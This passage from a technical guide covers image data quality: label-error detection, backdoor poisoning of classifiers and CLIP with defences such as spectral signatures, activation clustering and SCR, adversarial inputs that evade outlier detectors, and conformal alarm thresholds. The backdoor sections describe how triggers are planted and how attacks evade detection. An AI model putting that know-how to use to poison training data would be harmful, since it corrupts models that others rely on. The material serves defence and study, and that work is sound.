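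Quick rechecking of labels can make a data set worse. In one study, asking 11 people the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?" took about 38 seconds of work per box, compared with 125 seconds for the full procedure, but it introduced several hundred new errors. Low-quality checks in the study added more errors than they removed. The study covers one class in one data set, so the balance may differ elsewhere.

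A developer can also train a network to recognise label errors by creating some on purpose. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues delete some labels at random, change the class of others and add shapes that match no object. The network receives the image, the altered labels and another model's prediction, and learns to outline the errors. The approach works for boxes and for masks, which mark an object's exact pixels.

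On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with a class label for every pixel, the network found 96% of 3,106 artificial errors, and 40% of its proposals were correct. On the original labels, it found 70% of 459 known real errors, but only 6.6% of its proposals were correct, so a reviewer would have to check about 15 proposals for each real error. The number of wrong proposals rose only slightly, from 4,423 to 4,568, so precision fell mainly because there were far fewer known errors to find. The 459 known errors came from the proposals of this method and one competitor, so the 70% does not measure the share of all errors in the data set that the network found.

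Precision also varied widely between data sets. In a random sample of 200 images from each, 41% of the proposed errors were real in COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, but only 5.6% were real in ADE20K, which has 150 classes.

### Checking by vision-language models

When an object detector and a recorded label disagree, either may be wrong, and a person usually has to decide which. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model instead. In their tests, the researchers first compared a detector's boxes with the recorded ones, counting two boxes as a match if the area they shared was at least 65% of the area they covered together. For each mismatch, they gave the vision-language model a crop of the image with the box drawn on it and asked whether the box contained the named object and fitted it well enough.

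The researchers corrupted about 30% of the labels in a KITTI test set and measured how many of the detector's proposed errors each model confirmed.

| Model | Misplaced box | Wrong class | Missing label | Box around nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 74% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2, as released | 14% | 38% | 89% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned with written explanations | 90% | 97% | 95% | 100% |

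The general-purpose models detected wrong class labels well but often accepted badly placed boxes. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may judge box positions better. The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it was trained on errors that the researchers had created in the same way as those in the test.

With the fine-tuned model, the complete system found 92% of the artificial errors in KITTI, and 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It also worked with a poor detector. On nuImages, another driving data set, the researchers trained the detector on corrupted labels, and only 19% of its proposals were real errors. Checking these proposals with the vision-language model raised precision to 78%, and the system still found 77% of all the errors.

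AutoVDC flagged 71 boxes in the original KITTI labels, and 39 of them were real mistakes, mostly boxes around objects completely hidden from the camera. Precision was 55%, well below the 94% on deliberately corrupted labels, because real errors are much rarer than the added ones.

Vasa and colleagues also deleted every flagged label from a corrupted test set. This removed 696 of the 758 artificial errors, but also 46 valid labels. Those 46 often belonged to rare or ambiguous objects, which a developer may particularly want to keep, so the researchers recommend that a person check the labels the model flags.

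## Poisoned training images and inputs made to evade detection

Ordinary label errors and off-topic images are accidental, but an attacker chooses images that a detector will accept and can change them after learning how the detector works. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that even defining the search for planted images requires assumptions about the data or the attack. Every defence therefore depends on some assumption, which an attacker can try to violate.

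### Backdoor poisoning

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds training images that contain a pattern, called the trigger, so that the trained model assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a traffic-sign classifier that read stop signs with a sticky note on them as speed limit signs. Such a model classifies images without the trigger correctly, so its accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal the backdoor. The added images have wrong labels in a dirty-label attack but correct labels in a clean-label attack, so comparing images with labels cannot expose a clean-label attack.

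Methods for finding label errors can miss dirty-label attacks too. A network usually has a high loss on mislabelled images early in training, but it learns a trigger so easily that its loss on planted images is often unusually low. A search for high losses would rank such images among the cleanest. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes a 2021 method called Anti-Backdoor Learning that sets aside the images with the lowest loss early in training and later makes the network unlearn them.

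### Spectral signatures

A network that relies on a trigger tends to give the planted images distinctive features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for this trace one class at a time:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and collect the features h of all images with the same label.
2. Subtract the average features μ of the class from each image's features.
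3. Find the direction v in which the centred features vary most.
4. Score each image by how far it projects along that direction: S(x) = ((h − μ) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of planted images the developer thinks possible, and retrain the network from scratch.

Suppose a class has 90 clean images and ten planted ones, the averages of the two groups are 10 apart, and each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. Along the line between the groups, the total variance is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 10, so step 3 picks that line. The class average is 1 from the centre of the clean group and 9 from the centre of the planted group, so the scores at the two centres are 1 and 81. Removing 15 images should remove all ten planted images and five clean ones.

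Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate nearly all the planted images from the clean ones if the squared distance between the averages of the two groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the planted share and σ² is the largest variance within either group. This condition is harder to meet when the attacker plants fewer images. With a variance of 1, the averages must be about 8 apart if 10% of the images are planted, and about 24 apart if 1% are.

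The method's 16 main tests each added 250 or 500 planted images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In the worst test, the method missed 57 of 250 planted images, and in nine tests it removed them all. After retraining, the model misclassified images with the trigger about as often as a model trained on clean data did. The method also discards many good images, because it treats every class as a possible target. If the developer allows for 500 planted images, the method removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total.

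### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues start from a similar idea. A network recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by its appearance, but recognises a planted one by the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. The two kinds should therefore form separate groups:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, take the features from its last hidden layer and group them by class.
2. Compress each image's features to ten numbers.
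3. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every image to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
4. Decide whether either cluster consists of planted images.

The last step is necessary because k-means splits even a clean class into two clusters. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one cluster and then use it to classify the images in that cluster. If the retrained network assigns more of them to some other class than to their labeled class, they are probably poisoned.

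A test that needs less computation uses the size of the clusters, since planted images should form a small one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which concerns medical images, flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. Two clean classes in the tests by Chen and colleagues split 30 to 70, so this rule would have flagged the smaller cluster in both. The 2026 method also reports which images both of its detectors flag. Counting only those images reduces false alarms, but it leaves out any planted image that either detector misses.

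Activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of handwritten digit images as poisoned or clean, and made no mistakes on traffic signs. It still separated poisoned images from clean ones when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, even though that class had natural subgroups.

### Attacks that break the assumption

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both need planted and clean images to have clearly different features, and later attacks avoided creating that difference. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them planted. The detector was given the class to search and could flag 135 images, yet it found no planted images for most pairs of classes. A random selection of 135 images would have included about 17 planted ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible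 Defences* (2021) adds that the features may overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

*RPP* (2026) reports that existing defences find fewer planted images and raise more false alarms when some classes have many more images than others, as would be true of most camera-trap collections. It introduces a certified detector, meaning one with a mathematical guarantee under stated conditions, and reports that the detector remains effective on both balanced and imbalanced data.

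### Comparison with trusted images

A recent defence uses a small set of images that the developer knows to be clean. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, try to explain each suspect image as a mixture of trusted ones, then look for something that the unexplained parts have in common:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute features for the suspect and trusted images.
2. For each suspect image, find the weighted average of trusted images with the same label that comes closest to its features. Subtract this average to get a residual.
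3. In each class, estimate whether a group of residuals is shifted in a shared direction. Continue only with classes whose shift is far larger than is typical.
4. In those classes, flag the images whose residuals extend furthest in that direction, using a threshold set on the trusted images.

A large residual may only mean that an image is unusual but valid and the trusted images don't cover it. When Yang and colleagues scored images by the size of their residuals instead of by the shared direction, they found 16% of the planted images in CIFAR-100, compared with 99.9%. Skipping the class selection in step 3 raised the false-alarm rate to between 47% and 63%.

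SCR found at least 98% of the planted images in every test, across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On every data set, each of eight earlier detectors found less than 80% in at least one test. One of these, a refinement of spectral signatures called SPECTRE, averaged 86% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on the other two sets, even though it was given the target class and the number of planted images.

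SCR's false-alarm rate averaged between 0.2% and 2%, but when planted images are rare, even a low rate can mean that many of the flagged images are clean. In one CIFAR-10 test with 500 planted images, SCR detected 491 of them and wrongly flagged about 505 clean ones. Removing all the flagged images and retraining reduced the attacks' average success rate to below 1%, with little effect on overall accuracy.

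With its default of 30 trusted images per class, SCR would require checking 30,000 images for ImageNet. It also assumes the attacker has only one target class, and it was tested on small images. The 12 attacks were not designed to defeat SCR, so its 98% may not hold against an attacker who knows the method.

### Image-text data from the web

Models such as CLIP are trained on image-text pairs without class labels, so a detector cannot search the data class by class. An attack on CLIP can succeed by poisoning only 0.01% of the training pairs, whereas an attack on an ordinary classifier generally requires poisoning 1% to 10% of the training data, according to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025).

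One defence trains CLIP on the suspect data, draws random batches of images and measures how isolated each image is within its batch. The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. Planted images resemble each other, so in a search of the whole data set each would have close neighbours and might look normal. If 0.01% of the data set is planted, a planted image in a batch of 1,024 has a 90% chance of being the only one there, in which case all its neighbours are distant.

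Huang and colleagues tested this on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs they could still download. With a ResNet-50 as CLIP's image network, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of at least 0.97 against all ten attacks. With a vision transformer, it fell to 0.69 for a clean-label attack and 0.78 for an attack with several triggers and targets. Developers can avoid this weakness by cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training a different network.

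Removing the most isolated 10% of the data and retraining reduced the success rate to below 1% for most attacks. This discarded about 230,000 pairs to eliminate roughly 230 to 2,300 planted ones, but CLIP's accuracy hardly changed. Some of the discarded pictures were useless, such as placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available". Scoring the whole set took 15 minutes on four data-centre graphics processors, but training the model that supplies the features takes about 100 processor-hours.

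The search also found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. CC3M contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger pattern from their own model and from a published OpenCLIP model trained on a related data set. When they added the pattern to ImageNet pictures, their model gave the associated wrong answer 92% of the time and the published model did so 99% of the time. Checks for planted images can be useful even when a developer does not suspect an attack.

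Other defences look for a mismatch between an image and its caption. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) matches parts of the image with parts of the caption rather than relying on CLIP's overall similarity score, which can miss small inconsistencies.

### Altered images in deployment

An attacker with no access to the training data can still alter the images that a deployed system receives. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer, and an outlier detector may score the classifier's outputs as normal. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) applied ten attacks to ImageNet images and measured how well post-hoc detectors could separate the altered images from unaltered ones. Most of the attacks changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.

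The table shows AUROCs averaged over four networks. PRO is a recent detector that tries small changes to an image and keeps the lowest outlier score it finds.

| Detector | Ordinary outliers | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| GEN | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ViM | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| PRO | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| TriScore | 0.83 | 0.66 |

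All of these detectors do much worse on altered images. With a ResNet-50, one attack lowered the energy score's AUROC to 0.44, so the score rated the altered images as slightly more normal than the unaltered ones. The attacks altered pictures of known classes, so the results do not show how easily someone could disguise a real outlier.

### TriScore

TriScore combines three signals from the same classifier, on the theory that an altered image is less likely to look normal by all three:

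- Energy is computed after subtracting each class's average logit on normal images.
- Boundary fragility estimates how small a change in the features would cost the top class its lead. It divides the gap Δ between the top logit and the average of the next four by the length of the gap's gradient g, which measures how quickly the gap changes.
- Consistency under transformations compares the class probabilities for the original image with those for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped one.

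Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the fragility score for one view of the image is

B(x) = −log(Δ² / ‖g‖²)

If two images both have a gap of 6 but their gradients have lengths 2 and 6, their estimated distances from the boundary are 3 and 1. The second image has the higher fragility score because it is closer to the boundary, a difference that the gap alone does not capture. TriScore averages this score over the original, mirrored and cropped views.

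TriScore puts the three signals on a common scale using normal images, then gives more weight to any signal that exceeds its usual range. Suppose the scaled signals are 0, 3 and 0, and the second exceeds its limit by 2.5. The second signal's weight is exp(2.5/0.6) / (exp(2.5/0.6) + 2), or about 0.97, so the final score is 2.9, compared with 1 for a plain average.

Gursoy and Mansard compared TriScore with 15 other detectors on two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The middle columns give AUROCs on altered images, and the last column gives the share of altered images that TriScore flags at a threshold that flags 5% of normal ones.

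| Network | Best of the 15 others | TriScore | Altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.604 (PRO) | 0.621 | 13% |
| RegNet | 0.711 (PRO) | 0.720 | 11% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.620 (GEN) | 0.631 | 6% |
| Swin-T | 0.654 (GEN) | 0.659 | 7% |

TriScore had the highest average AUROC on every network, but by less than 0.02. At a practical threshold, it missed most altered images, though flagging images at random would catch only 5% of them. On ordinary outliers, seven of the 15 other detectors had a higher average AUROC. TriScore also needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes per image.

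In this comparison, the attackers tried to fool only the classifier, not the detector. Gursoy and Mansard also tested an attacker who knew how TriScore worked and tried to defeat both. With the threshold set at 5% false alarms, 86% to 99% of the images were misclassified and not flagged, depending on the network. When the same type of attack targeted only the classifier, the share was 16% to 77%. They conclude that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who adapts to it.

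### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training, which means training a network on altered images, makes the network harder to fool. It does not guarantee protection against new attacks, and it tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

A certified detector has a proven limit on how much an attacker can change its score. Suppose the proof shows that altering each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels can lower an outlier's score by at most 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, an outlier that scores 0.9 will still raise an alarm after any such change, but one that scores 0.7 may not. The proof does not cover larger changes or a sticker on a traffic sign, and it does not help with outliers that the detector already accepts as normal. Certification can also reduce accuracy, because a score that changes little between similar images is worse at separating normal images from outliers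 that closely resemble them.

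## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid as data change

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on how rare outliers are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of outliers and wrongly flags 5% of normal images, which gives an AUROC of 0.96 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If a service receives a million images a day and 0.1% are outliers, the detector flags 800 outliers and 49,950 normal images each day, so only about one alarm in 63 is real.

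With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses most of the outliers. To keep false alarms to 800 a day, it can flag only 0.08% of normal images, and at that threshold it catches about 250 of the 1,000 outliers. When outliers are rare, a workable threshold therefore lies among the most extreme scores of normal images.

### Percentile and extreme-value thresholds

Most developers score a calibration set of normal images and use a high percentile of the scores as the threshold. With the 95th percentile, about 5% of later normal images will cause false alarms if they come from the same source. Because this procedure uses no outliers, it does not control how many the detector accepts. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, report that detectors with such thresholds accepted between 32% and 91% of outliers on the OpenOOD benchmark with CIFAR-10 as the normal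 data.

Low false-alarm rates also require many calibration images. With 1,000 of them, only one score lies above the 99.9th percentile, so a single odd picture can move the threshold a long way. Extreme-value theory offers a way to fit a curve to the highest scores and extrapolate. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Controllable Data Augmentation* (2023) gives the standard approximation, called the generalized Pareto distribution. For scores above a high level u, the chance of exceeding u by more than x is

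P(S − u > x | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) distinguishes bounded tails (ξ < 0), exponential tails (ξ = 0) and heavy tails (ξ > 0).

Suppose u is the 95th percentile and σ is 1. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means flagging one in 50 of the normal images that score above u. The threshold is u + 3.9 with an exponential tail, but u + 7.4 with ξ = 0.3. A calibration set of 1,000 images has only 50 scores above u, too few to tell these two tails apart reliably. So although the fit can give a usable threshold from limited data, it does not guarantee the false-alarm rate.

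### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value comes with a guarantee and needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. For an image x and n calibration scores, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S(x)) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new image's score, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A normal image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 0.5% chance of landing in the top five. Flagging every image with p ≤ 0.05 therefore causes false alarms on at most 5% of normal images, on average. Adding one to both counts makes this false-alarm guarantee exact for a calibration set of any size. The rule is still, in effect, a percentile threshold.

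*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains that the guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of images, provided the images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee does not cover how many outliers the detector catches, so even a useless score gives valid p-values.

The detector must not learn from the calibration images or the new ones. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) that several detectors in a popular software library break this rule because their scoring function is not fixed after training. For developers with few normal images, they describe variants that train the detector several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and calibrate on the parts left out. These use the data more efficiently but give weaker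 guarantees.

Outliers that slip into the calibration set usually make the detector flag too few new outliers, as experiments in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) showed. If ten high-scoring outliers are hidden among 999 calibration images, even an obvious new outlier may get a p-value of 0.011 instead of 0.001. Deleting every suspicious calibration image would also remove unusual normal ones, which lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms. The paper instead proposes having people label a small number of the suspicious images, such as 50, and removing only the confirmed outliers.

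### Controlling the share of false alarms among flagged images

A 5% false-alarm rate was what produced 49,950 false alarms in the opening example. A developer who has to pay for someone to check each alarm may prefer to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged images that are in fact normal. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m images:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
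2. Compare the k-th lowest with the limit (k/m) × α, where α is the target FDR.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and flag the k images with the lowest p-values.

Here is the procedure for five images and a target of 10%.

| k | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.08 | No |
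| 5 | 0.7 | 0.10 | No |

The procedure flags three images. It flags the one with p = 0.04 only because two others have lower p-values. If 0.04 had been the lowest p-value of the five, its limit would have been 0.02 and the procedure would have flagged nothing.

Rare outliers are therefore hard to flag. For a lone outlier among 10,000 images, the limit is 0.1/10,000, or 0.00001. The lowest possible conformal p-value with n calibration images is 1/(n + 1), so flagging that outlier requires about 100,000 calibration images. If the batch contained 100 outliers that all scored higher than every calibration image, 999 calibration images would be enough.

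Controlling the FDR also does not make the score better at separating outliers from normal images. With the detector from the opening example and a target of 10%, the procedure would flag only about 17 of the million images and miss more than 98% of the outliers. Flagging even those few would require more than half a million calibration images. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag any images. Some versions can handle images that arrive one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these are more conservative because they cannot use later p-values.

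### Guarantees for one calibration set and one batch

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, but the developer has only one. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result to show that the true false-alarm rate varies across calibration sets, following a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

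With 999 calibration images and a 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. With the same number of images and a 0.1% target, about one calibration set in seven gives more than twice the intended rate. The relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration images and α is the target rate, so a target ten times lower needs about ten times as many images for the same relative precision.

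Bates and colleagues also give a correction that makes the p-values valid for the particular calibration set used, with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. The correction raises every small p-value. With 1,000 calibration images, 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the lowest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The detector then catches fewer outliers, and flagging the lone outlier among 10,000 images would take about 460,000 calibration images instead of 100,000.

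The FDR is an average too. A procedure with an FDR of 10% may flag mostly normal images in one batch and none in the next. The guarantee also fails if the developer sees too few alarms and then loosens the target. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, address both problems by bounding the actual share of false alarms in the batch at hand:

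1. Simulate many batches of p-values for normal images. This takes only random numbers, because the ranks of normal images do not depend on what the images show or how the detector scores them.
2. Find a curve that, in 90% of the simulated batches, stays above the number of p-values below every possible threshold.
3. For a chosen threshold, divide the curve's value by the number of images actually flagged.

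Suppose 60 images in a batch of 1,000 have p ≤ 0.01, and the curve allows at most 24 normal images with p-values that low. Then, with 90% confidence, at most 24 of the 60 alarms (40%) are false. The bound holds for every threshold at once, so the developer can look at the results before choosing a threshold. In tests by Song and colleagues, these bounds were considerably tighter than earlier ones that rely on general inequalities.

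### When the normal images change

All these methods lose their guarantees if normal images in deployment differ from those in the calibration set. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect in 96 combinations of models and data sets, covering images, text and documents. Thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 10% produced a rate of 19.4% on test data, while thresholds set on held-out test data produced 10.0%.

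The stale thresholds came from training data, which a network often fits more closely than new data. Part of the excess may therefore come from reusing training images rather than from any change in the world, and a separate calibration set would avoid this. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) provides some independent support from outside computer vision. It found that fixed thresholds held up well in stable conditions but could quickly become invalid when measurements from cloud servers drifted.

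If developers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration images. Suppose night images make up 20% of the calibration set but 60% of the images a camera now takes. Each night image then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each daytime image a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Suppose also that the calibration set has 1,000 images, of which 30 night images and 10 daytime ones score at least as high as a new night image. The new image's p-value is about 0.04 without the weights and about 0.10 with them, so a threshold of 0.05 no longer flags it after reweighting.

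Reweighting only works for conditions that the calibration set contains. If the set has no foggy pictures, reweighting can't show how normal foggy pictures score. Hennhöfer and colleagues add that the weights usually have to be estimated, which makes the guarantee approximate, and that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure loses its exact guarantee with weighted p-values.

### Detecting drift from many images

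A change too small to make any single image stand out may still be visible in a batch. If 80 of 1,000 images have p ≤ 0.05 when about 50 are expected, the source has probably changed, or the batch contains outliers. Fisher's test combines the p-values of a batch into one number, −2 Σ log pᵢ, and raises an alarm if that number is higher than chance would explain.

The standard version of Fisher's test fails with conformal p-values because it assumes that they are independent. They all come from the same calibration set, so if that set contains too few high scores, every new image gets a p-value that is too low. The correlation between any two images' p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but these correlations add up across the many pairs in a large batch. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the variance of Fisher's statistic is four times what the test assumes. Bates and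 colleagues showed that a test meant to raise a false alarm for 5% of normal batches then does so for 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. They give a corrected version that accounts for the relative sizes of the two sets. They also proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not need such a correction, because its average guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence.

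Repeating a test increases the chance of a false alarm. A valid 5% test run on independent data every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that common monitoring methods, including tests on a rolling window, do not control this growing risk. It introduces a monitor that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set limit.

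Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a similar method for conformal p-values, called a conformal martingale. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor for each new image:

Mₙ = Πᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1)

With ε = 0.5, an image with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, one with p = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one with p = 1 halves it. For normal images the factor averages exactly 1, so the total rarely becomes large unless low p-values keep coming. If all the images are normal, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

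This limit holds only if each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones, which a single fixed calibration set does not ensure. The total also tends to shrink over long normal periods, which delays detection of a later change. The software by Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore includes a version that restarts repeatedly. An alarm shows that the stream has changed, but it does not identify which images are outliers.

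### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors learn continuously from the images they receive instead of waiting for a drift alarm. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) illustrates the possible benefit with simulated scores. After learning from the outliers, the detector could lower its threshold from 1.96 to 1.35. It then caught 90% of the outliers, about 40 percentage points more than before, but accepted 4 percentage points fewer of the normal images.

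*OODD* (2025) describes a detector that keeps a dictionary of features from the images that looked most like outliers. A new image gets a higher outlier score if it resembles these entries. Nobody checks the entries, so a normal image can enter by mistake and raise the scores of similar normal images. Those images then become more likely to enter too.

Balachandran calls this self-poisoning and models it with one equation. If ρ is the share of dictionary entries that are really normal, the expected share of normal images among the next entries is

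q(ρ) = a + bρ

The fraction of wrong entries in the dictionary, ρ, stops changing when q(ρ) = ρ, which gives ρ = a/(1 − b), capped at 1. With a = 0.05, a tenth of the entries end up wrong if b = 0.5, and all of them do if b = 0.95. In Balachandran's tests, a was about 0.05 and b was between 0.93 and 0.96 for every combination of model and data.

Self-poisoning is worst when outliers are rare and arrive in bursts, as they might from a camera trap. The detectors Balachandran tested add a fixed share of each batch to their dictionary of outliers, so a batch with no outliers still contributes its most unusual normal images. When at most 10% of images were outliers and they arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the dictionary entries were normal images, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.163 relative to the same detector without updates. In a repeat with new random seeds, it fell by 0.114. Detectors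 that collect normal examples instead of outliers lost only 0.026.

Two other papers describe the same kind of error. *AUTO* (2023) reports that its self-updating detector could mistake normal images for outliers early on. *TINS* (2026), which learns new negative names for a CLIP-based detector during use, warns that difficult normal images can contaminate the list of names. Neither paper tests Balachandran's equation, but both support the mechanism behind it.

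Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, compares each candidate with a frozen reserve of normal images and never with the dictionary itself, so earlier mistakes cannot make later ones more likely. Balachandran proved that this holds even if an attacker chooses the outliers. In the main tests, an image could enter the dictionary only if its conformal p-value was below about 0.006. Across 4,800 test runs, the share of wrong entries never exceeded 11.1%. The reserve in the tests came from held-out evaluation data. The proof assumes that the reserve still represents current normal images, so an old reserve would give weaker protection.

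WARDEN prevents the damage but does not improve detection. It ranks images by the original score, so its AUROC equals that of the frozen detector. Because it splits its false-alarm allowance between the original score and the dictionary, it caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer outliers than the original score did with the full allowance. On the features Balachandran tested, a developer would have done better to leave the detector frozen and update only the threshold.

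### Recalibrating without labels

A threshold can be updated by recomputing the percentile on recent images, but those may include outliers. CDC, also from Balachandran, allows for this by estimating an upper limit π on the share of outliers and flagging only the top α(1 − π) of recent images, where α is the false-alarm target. If α is 10% and π is 20%, CDC flags the top 8%. At least 80% of the images are normal, so even if every flagged image were normal, the false-alarm rate would be at most 8/80, or 10%. CDC also adds a small margin for chance.

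In 1,695 test runs where drift had raised the false-alarm rate well above the target, CDC lowered that rate to below 10% every time and to 4.2% on average. In the median run, it caught 67% as many outliers as a threshold set with labelled test data. The method requires a high enough estimate of π, which nobody can verify without labels. A developer can instead fix a maximum share of outliers in advance, and the guarantee then holds as long as the true share stays below that maximum.

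Balachandran proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a threshold that once flagged 10% of normal images now flags 14.5% of recent images. There may be no outliers, only normal images that have become more varied. Or the normal images may be unchanged, and 5% of the stream may now be outliers whose scores are distributed like those of the most unusual normal images. That also gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%, and the scores look exactly the same in both cases.

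A method that uses only unlabelled images has to set the same threshold in both cases. To keep false alarms at 10% in the first case, it can flag only 10 of every 14.5 images above the old threshold, so in the second case it catches at most 69% of the outliers. The general limit is α/(π + α(1 − π)), where π is now the true share of outliers. This limit applies in the worst case, and a method can do better when outliers score higher than unusual normal images.

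### Thresholds set with human feedback

Labeling some of the incoming images removes the ambiguity. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses such labels to limit the share of outliers that the detector accepts, which the paper calls the false positive rate. An expert checks every flagged image and a random sample of the accepted ones. If the sample is 20%, for example, each outlier found in it counts as five. If the expert then confirms 90 outliers among the flagged images and finds two in the sample, the detector has accepted an estimated 10 of 100 outliers, a false positive rate of 10%.

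The system starts by flagging every image. It flags fewer only when the estimated share of missed outliers, plus a margin of error, is below the limit. The margin is valid at all times and for all thresholds together, so checking the estimate after every image does not weaken the guarantee.

This approach needs many outliers before it saves any work. In simulations with a 5% limit, when 20% of images were outliers, the system had to process 1,770 images before it could accept any without review. When 2.5% were outliers, it had to process 14,167. Both figures correspond to about 354 outliers, so at the 0.1% rate of the opening example, experts would have to review roughly 354,000 images first.

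The share of outliers missed can change when a new kind of outlier appears, but not when the normal images change. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore estimate this share from a sliding window of recent outliers. A short window responds sooner but leaves a wider margin of error, so the system has to send more normal images for review. A more cautious option is to empty the window and go back to flagging every image when the system detects a change.

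ASAT, by Yamada and colleagues, uses the same labels to retrain the outlier score as well as to adjust the threshold. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and starting from the energy score, it eventually accepted over 40% more normal images than a method that adjusted only the threshold, while missing fewer than 5% of the outliers. When the outliers changed from Places365 scenes to CIFAR-100 objects, ASAT at first missed more outliers than the threshold-only method because its score had become specialised to the old ones, but it soon recovered.

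The experiments used a smaller margin of error than the proof, which assumes that the outliers do not change. Yamada and colleagues also assumed that the experts' labels were correct, and they did not test covariate shift such as added noise or a change in resolution.

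## Deciding what to do with flagged images

A high outlier score shows that an image is unusual but not why, and the right treatment depends on the reason. After looking at a flagged image, a developer can keep it as it is, remove it, give it less weight in training, correct its label, or collect more images like it. The table shows the usual choices for a camera-trap collection.

| Reason for the flag | Example | Usual treatment |
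|---|---|---|
| Damaged file | Half the frame is grey | Remove it and repair the camera or connection |
| Wrong label | A clear picture of a zebra labelled "impala" | Relabel it |
| Label that nobody can settle | A distant antelope at night | Give it less weight or leave it out |
| Off-topic picture | Moving grass | Remove it or use it as an example outlier |
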